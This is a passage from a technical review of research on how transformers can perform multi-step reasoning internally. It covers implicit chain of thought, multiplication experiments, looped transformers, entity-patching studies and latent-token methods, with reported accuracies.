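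The proof guarantees only that the model can handle chains twice as long as those it trained on. If the actions are all the possible rearrangements of five values, 24 of the 120, or one in five, send 1 to 2. An irrelevant line can give the right answer by luck, which leaves less pressure to find the right line. The team blames these lucky lines for the difference between rearrangements and additions, but they are equally common in both, since one addition in five is also lucky.

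The model can learn to solve longer chains by *self-training*. It solves problems twice as long as before, trains on its own solutions, and repeats. After a number of rounds proportional to log *d*, it can solve the longest chains the vocabulary allows. The experiments match the theory. Models trained on short chains of additions modulo 6 were nearly perfect on much longer ones. Models trained on rearrangements of five items generalized poorly at first, but did as well after several rounds of self-training.

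The proof depends on strong simplifications. No variable appears in two different places in a chain, the vocabulary is very large compared with the number of values, and only the two blocks of the attention matrix that compare variable names can change. This last restriction builds in the search by name that the models of Anil and colleagues failed to learn. The theorem also covers the accuracy of each step only when all earlier steps are correct, so it doesn't directly account for chains that go wrong early. The error it allows per step shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and whole chains will usually be correct if that error shrinks faster than the chains get longer.

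## Training a model to keep the steps inside

A model can learn to write every step of a chain correctly and still fail when it has to answer without writing them. Examples with written steps train the model to make one hop in each pass through its layers, using values already in the text. A direct answer requires all the hops in a single pass, and these examples give the model little practice at that.

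Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in 2023, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*. They pretrained a 12-layer GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 invented people until it could give the birth date or university major of almost any of them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions that need one more step, such as whether a person was born in an even month, or which of two people has the major placed higher in an invented ranking of 100 majors. About half of the training examples wrote out the fact ("October") before the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. A special token controlled which kind of response the model gave, so they could test the same model both ways on people left out of the fine-tuning.

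| Question | Guessing | Trained on answers only | Trained on both, answering directly | Trained on both, writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd birth month | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Later birth month of two | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Rank of major, modulo 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Higher-ranked major of two | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |

Training examples that wrote out the fact raised accuracy on direct answers by one to three points. In a copy of the model that had first practiced recalling single facts, they lowered direct accuracy on comparing birth months from 88.6% to 82.9%. The missing value is a stored fact, so the model may recall it too late or in the wrong form. Numbers given in the prompt were easier to work with even in 2023, when GPT-4 could tell, without writing the sum, whether two small numbers added up to an even number.

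Whether newer pretrained models do better is hard to measure, because they often write steps when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models answered at length a third of the time. The team then forced direct answers by beginning each answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. The most accurate of the 36 models tested gained 2.7 points from a chain of thought compared with its requested direct answers, but 16.0 points compared with its forced ones.

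Training can create the same illusion that a model is doing the steps internally. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models that have one mode with written reasoning and one without. Reinforcement learning improved the mode without written reasoning, but a large part of the gain came from the model writing out reasoning in that mode anyway. Small networks that can output only the answer give cleaner evidence.

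### Removing the written steps a few at a time

Deng and colleagues developed *implicit chain of thought*, which first trains a model on complete written steps, then deletes a few tokens from the start of the chain at each stage until only the question and the answer remain. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* to teach a transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. For a smaller problem, 12 × 34, the chain would be 48 + 360 (408), where 48 is 12 × 4, 360 is 12 × 30 and 408 is the running sum, and training would delete the 48 first.

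The network trained on 80,800 problems, with eight more tokens of the chain removed after each pass. After 13 passes it solved all 1,000 test problems. An identical network trained only on questions and answers solved about 1%, even after 60 passes. A network with 12 layers and eight heads also stayed near 1%.

The difficulty lies in the middle digits of the product. Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be the last digits of the two numbers, $a_1$ and $b_1$ the digits before them, and so on. Digit $c_k$ of the product, again counted from the end, follows from

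$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \right\rfloor$$

where *r* is the carry. For 12 × 34, the running total $\hat{c}_0$ is 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. Next, $\hat{c}_1$ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. Finally, $\hat{c}_2$ is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. The 10 is an intermediate value, and so is each product that goes into it. With four-digit numbers, $c_3$ depends on ten such products.

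The network trained only on answers first learned the last two digits of the product, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and its leading digit, $c_7$, and then $c_2$. It never learned $c_3$ to $c_6$, although by then these digits were the only remaining source of error. Bai and colleagues conclude that it had settled into a solution that ignores the distant digits, and that small adjustments to this solution don't lead to the right one.

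In the successful network, each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number at a time, so the attending position can hold their product. To write $c_2$, the network needs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, plus the carry from earlier products. It has collected $a_2$ and $b_0$ at the position of $b_0$, the other two pairs at the position of $b_2$, and the pairs that produce the carry at the position of $c_0$, which it has already written. The second layer attends to these positions when it predicts $c_2$. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching partial products and retrieving them later.

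The evidence for caching comes mainly from the heads' attention patterns, averaged over 1,000 problems. Changing one input digit also affected the right output digits in the successful network, while the unsuccessful network missed the effect of early input digits on the middle output digits. A linear probe read $\hat{c}_k$ from the second layer much more accurately in the successful network. A linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply two digits that the vector stores separately, so this suggests that the network had formed the products. None of these tests replaces a cached product with another to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

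The network also has more passes and more storage than a model that answers a question about a variable chain with a single token. Its answer is eight digits long, so it makes eight passes, and the positions of the digits it has written serve as storage.

Bai and colleagues then removed the written chain altogether and added a second training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(w_h \cdot z_{h,k} - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

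Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $z_{h,k}$ is the output of second-layer head *h* where the network predicts digit *k*, and $w_h$ is a linear map trained along with the network. The added term rewards two heads for encoding the running total. With it, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps, and it learned a similar pattern of attention. The method requires knowing in advance which quantity the heads should encode.

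*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the problem's layout instead. Writing the digits in a row puts related digits far apart. On a grid of digit products, a rule that uses only neighboring cells needs just 321 parameters. This shows that multiplication is simple in the right layout, but not how a language model, which reads text in a row, would find that layout.

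### Steps or shortcuts

A network that answers directly after such training may not be carrying out the steps it used to write. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, gave small transformers a starting state and 15 to 25 inputs and asked for the final state. In most tasks, the state is a number, and each input is added to it, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. In another, each input rearranges three items.

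In 30 runs of each setup, networks trained only on final states failed, and those trained on every intermediate state succeeded. Gradually removing the intermediate states during training often worked too, sometimes with a single layer. A single layer can't perform 25 steps in a row, so it must use a shortcut, such as adding all the numbers at once. At a fixed number of parameters, wide networks learned more reliably than deep ones, and networks with 25 layers, enough for one step per layer, did badly.

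When the researchers tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs with skewed totals, far fewer of the direct-answer networks kept their accuracy, while the networks that wrote their steps lost little or none. Division by 11 or 13 was also harder to learn than division by 14, 15 or 16. The researchers conjecture that a network can track a remainder for 14 as separate remainders for 2 and 7, which is impossible for primes like 11 and 13. But this doesn't explain the result for 16, which can't be split this way either.

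*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reports a similar weakness on chains of variable equations. Models trained to answer directly did well when the equations always came in the same order and failed when they were shuffled during training. They made more mistakes when several equations subtracted a variable, as in b = 7 − a. If every equation only adds a number, a model can add up the numbers without tracking the variables. Subtracting a variable reverses the sign of every number that went into it, so the model has to know which numbers those are.

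Tsilivis and colleagues also ran the closest newer counterpart to the 2023 test, and their result was more encouraging. They trained one network on a mixture of chains of every length, from no written steps to all of them, with a hint about how long the answer should be. Such networks could learn both to write the full chain and to answer directly, without a schedule for removing steps. The 2023 mixture had only examples with the fact and examples without it, and the model had to recall the missing value from its weights. In the newer test, all the inputs were in the prompt.

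For sparse parity, the team proves that gradual removal works in a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose the secret positions are again 1, 2 and 4. In the first stage, the training text contains all the running results, and the last input position learns to write the first one, which is bit 1. The next stage drops that result, so the same position has to write the second one, which combines bits 1 and 2. It already uses bit 1, so it has to find only bit 2. The last stage adds bit 4 in the same way. Training therefore searches for one position at a time instead of all three at once, and each stage needs a number of examples proportional to the cube of the input length, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes a feed-forward part that can already tell odd sums from even ones. The finished network adds all the secret bits together and checks whether the sum is odd, so here too it doesn't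 compute the running results one by one.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer reuses the same layers, so it can handle each hop in a separate pass without writing out the steps, and one stored copy of a fact can serve every hop. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a single layer run six times scored at least 99.5% on strings in which each hop leads back to an earlier letter. In a small replication, *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026), a looped model scored only about 66% on this kind of task, compared with 47% for one layer used once and 61% for six separate layers. Extra loops did not help a network count beyond its training range in that replication.

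Loops may also make the method easier to learn. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), looped models learned to follow chains given in the prompt, while ordinary models with the same total depth and eight times as many parameters failed with the same training. The ordinary models could represent the solution, because they succeeded with a lower learning rate or with training signals for their middle layers.

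Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained looped transformers from scratch on final answers alone and tested them on stored facts. These models run the same block of four layers repeatedly. The first tests used two-hop questions that combined facts never combined in training, which Wang and colleagues' ordinary network had failed to answer. A model that ran the block once also failed. A model that ran it twice learned to answer such questions after about 7,000 passes over the data, and one that ran it four times learned after about 2,000.

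They then moved to longer chains among 200 entities, adding one hop to the training questions whenever the network passed 95% on the current length.

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain solved with extra loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

When run with no more loops than in training, the networks did poorly on any chain longer than those they had trained on. Extra loops helped only the networks that had trained with more than four. The eight-loop network had also trained on longer chains than the six-loop network, so the team trained both on chains of up to 12 hops. The six-loop network then reached 14 hops and the eight-loop network 19, so the number of training loops matters apart from the length of the training chains.

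A network trained with a varying number of loops needed over 1.3 million training steps to master four hops, and then fewer than 8,000 for each further hop. After it had learned 20 hops, 50 training steps on 21-hop questions were enough to bring its accuracy above 90%. The network seems to have learned a reusable step, although accuracy alone can't establish that.

### Swapping one entity for another

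In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) used probes to study the six-loop network that Kohli and colleagues released. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, but not the entities in between. Over successive loops, the probes could decode these bridge entities in chain order, each at the position of the relation that leads to it.

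To test whether the network uses the intermediate entities it encodes, the team patched its vectors on ten-hop questions. Suppose one chain has reached Ann after four relations, another has reached Bob, and the remaining six relations are the same in both. The patch replaces the part of the vector that encodes Ann with the part that encodes Bob. If the network continues from the encoded entity, it should answer with the entity that the six relations lead to from Bob.

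The model gave that answer in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the loop patched. From the second loop on, replacing a random part of the same size succeeded 68 to 82 percentage points less often. The first-loop result is weaker because the random patch succeeded 51% of the time there. One loop after a patch in loops two to four, probes detected the next two entities of Bob's chain in 81% to 98% of cases, the third less often and the fourth hardly at all. A loop therefore covers two or three hops. Patches in the first four loops almost never changed the answer before the fifth loop, which suggests that the model carried the new entity through the remaining hops rather than simply reading it out.

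A further test used two chains that reach the same entity through different relations. Swapping the entity part of the vector between them preserved the original answer in 99.57% to 99.87% of cases. This swap is a mild change, since the two entity parts should be similar. Swapping the whole vector also transfers any other information from the other chain, and it still preserved 98.33% to 99.52% of answers. The network apparently represents an entity in the same usable form whichever relations led to it, which the networks that failed at stored facts seemed not to do. The causal tests cover only one trained network, and only questions for which probes could read every entity up to the patched one with high confidence.

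### Grading each loop

The training loss for a looped transformer usually covers only the last loop's output, which can delay recall. Massoli and colleagues trained eight-loop networks on single facts about invented people. The facts were almost fully readable after 3.9 loops on average with 20,000 people, and after 6.7 with 100,000. A network that needs most of its loops to recall one fact would have few loops left for a second hop. When the team applied the loss to every loop, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop.

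Grading also determines where in the model a value is easy to read. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) traced the unstated value "Italy" through Ouro as the model completed a sentence about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Ouro's training grades the end of each loop, where the internal state corresponds to words. The next loop converts that state back into another form.

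In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) modified the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B so that its middle 12 layers repeat, with the output of the first six layers fed back in at every loop. A prompt might list "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve. Eve passes to Kai" in scrambled order and ask who comes three steps after Ben. Shapiro trained each loop on a different hop, so the model's readout had to be Max after the first loop, Eve after the second and Kai after the third.

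For the last 1,000 training steps, Shapiro graded only the final answer. The intermediate readouts were still correct in 625 of 640 cases. When the model ran more loops than a question needed, 93% of the extra readouts gave the next name in the chain, so each loop applies the rule once more. Training a 6-million-parameter add-on with the original weights frozen worked about as well overall as retraining the whole 180-million-parameter block.

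Models trained on chains of up to 4, 6, 8 and 12 hops were usefully accurate up to about 5.8, 9.0, 11.6 and 17.9 hops, roughly one and a half times the trained length. Accuracy fell quickly beyond that, with the model trained to 12 hops scoring 70% at 18 hops and 11% at 22. Shapiro also compared the model trained to 8 hops with versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned in other ways.

| Model | 1 to 14 hops | 11 to 14 hops |
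|---|---|---|
| Looped, each loop graded | 84.0% | 53.1% |
| Same size, writes its steps | 72.1% | 2.5% |
| Same size, direct answer | 27.7% | 11.7% |
| Three times larger, direct answer | 36.6% | 11.3% |

The comparison with written steps is unclear, partly because the models had different training histories. The model that wrote its steps solved 127 of 128 chains of ten hops, 13 of 128 chains of eleven and none beyond that. Shapiro suggests that the text gets too long for a small model to keep coherent. But the test capped the length of the output, and the model generated a median of 96 tokens whatever the length of the chain, so the sudden drop may instead have occurred because the written steps no longer fit under the cap.

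### Vectors in place of words

Other methods keep the extra tokens but fill them with vectors instead of words. *Coconut*, by Hao and colleagues, gradually replaces written steps with *latent tokens*, in which the model's final vector at one position becomes the input at the next. Each step still gets its own forward pass.

The latent tokens are often unnecessary. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing them barely changed Coconut's answers and concluded that they act mostly as placeholders. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), Coconut can solve the logic puzzles in the ProsQA test without them. The same study found, however, that on school math problems the tokens do encode reasoning steps, which the model's own output step can translate into words. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four systems that use latent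 tokens to reason about images. For each system, at least one kind of uninformative replacement for the tokens left accuracy about the same.

Supervision helps here too. *SIM-CoT* (2025) trains each latent token to encode a particular written step. With this training, a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 96% of the accuracy it had with written steps, at up to 1.9 times the speed. These results show that the method works well, but an intervention would be needed to show that the answer depends on the value in each latent token.

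Vectors from written reasoning can improve short answers even without training. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) rotated the last vector of a direct prompt toward a direction taken from the model's own reasoning on that question. Across 25 tasks, the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it scored with a full chain of thought. But they built each direction by sorting vectors according to whether they led to the correct answer, so the direction may contain part of the answer, and the model still wrote a short response.

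### Knowing when to stop, and learning a second rule

The training methods that succeed mostly avoid requiring several unfamiliar steps at once. Gradual removal of written steps adds a little hidden work at each stage, Kohli and colleagues add one hop at a time, and the losses of Bai and colleagues and of Shapiro apply directly to the intermediate values. Looped models still don't always match models trained on written steps. Zhang and colleagues note that their looped transformer fell short of perfect accuracy on facts that training had never combined, while training on written steps came close to 100%. *DiscoLoop* narrows this gap by feeding each loop the decoded word as well as the vector. Pretrained looped models can relay a value through only a few lines without an add-on like that of Jin and colleagues.

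A looped model also has to stop after the right number of loops. In Kohli and colleagues' networks, the right answer's lead over its closest rival grew with each loop, peaked and then shrank, which they call *overthinking*. Training with a varying number of loops slowed the decline but did not prevent it. They got better results by stopping once the output no longer changed and the model's confidence was high. Shapiro's model overshoots if it runs too long, since every loop moves one name further. Given the right number of loops, it answered 98.8% of questions correctly. A component that Shapiro trained to choose the number of loops was right for only 9.1% of questions, although each question includes the number of steps to take.

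The skill is also tied to the format the model learned it in. When Shapiro rephrased the task as a story about people passing along a token, accuracy was about 17% until the model had trained on such stories. Having first trained on the original format did help the model learn the stories faster.

Shapiro found it harder to teach the model a second rule, the reverse lookup, which finds who passes *to* a given person. Trained on this rule alone, the model solved 63 of 64 problems when the prompt spelled out the reversed links. When training also included practice on the original rule, the model solved all 64 reversed problems and kept its skill on the original format, but its accuracy on plain-language prompts fell by 5.9 points, almost twice the limit Shapiro had set in advance. In the version with the small add-on, 100 training steps cut accuracy on the original task to 9% at the worst chain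 length, and the model could then solve only 2 of the 64 reversed problems.
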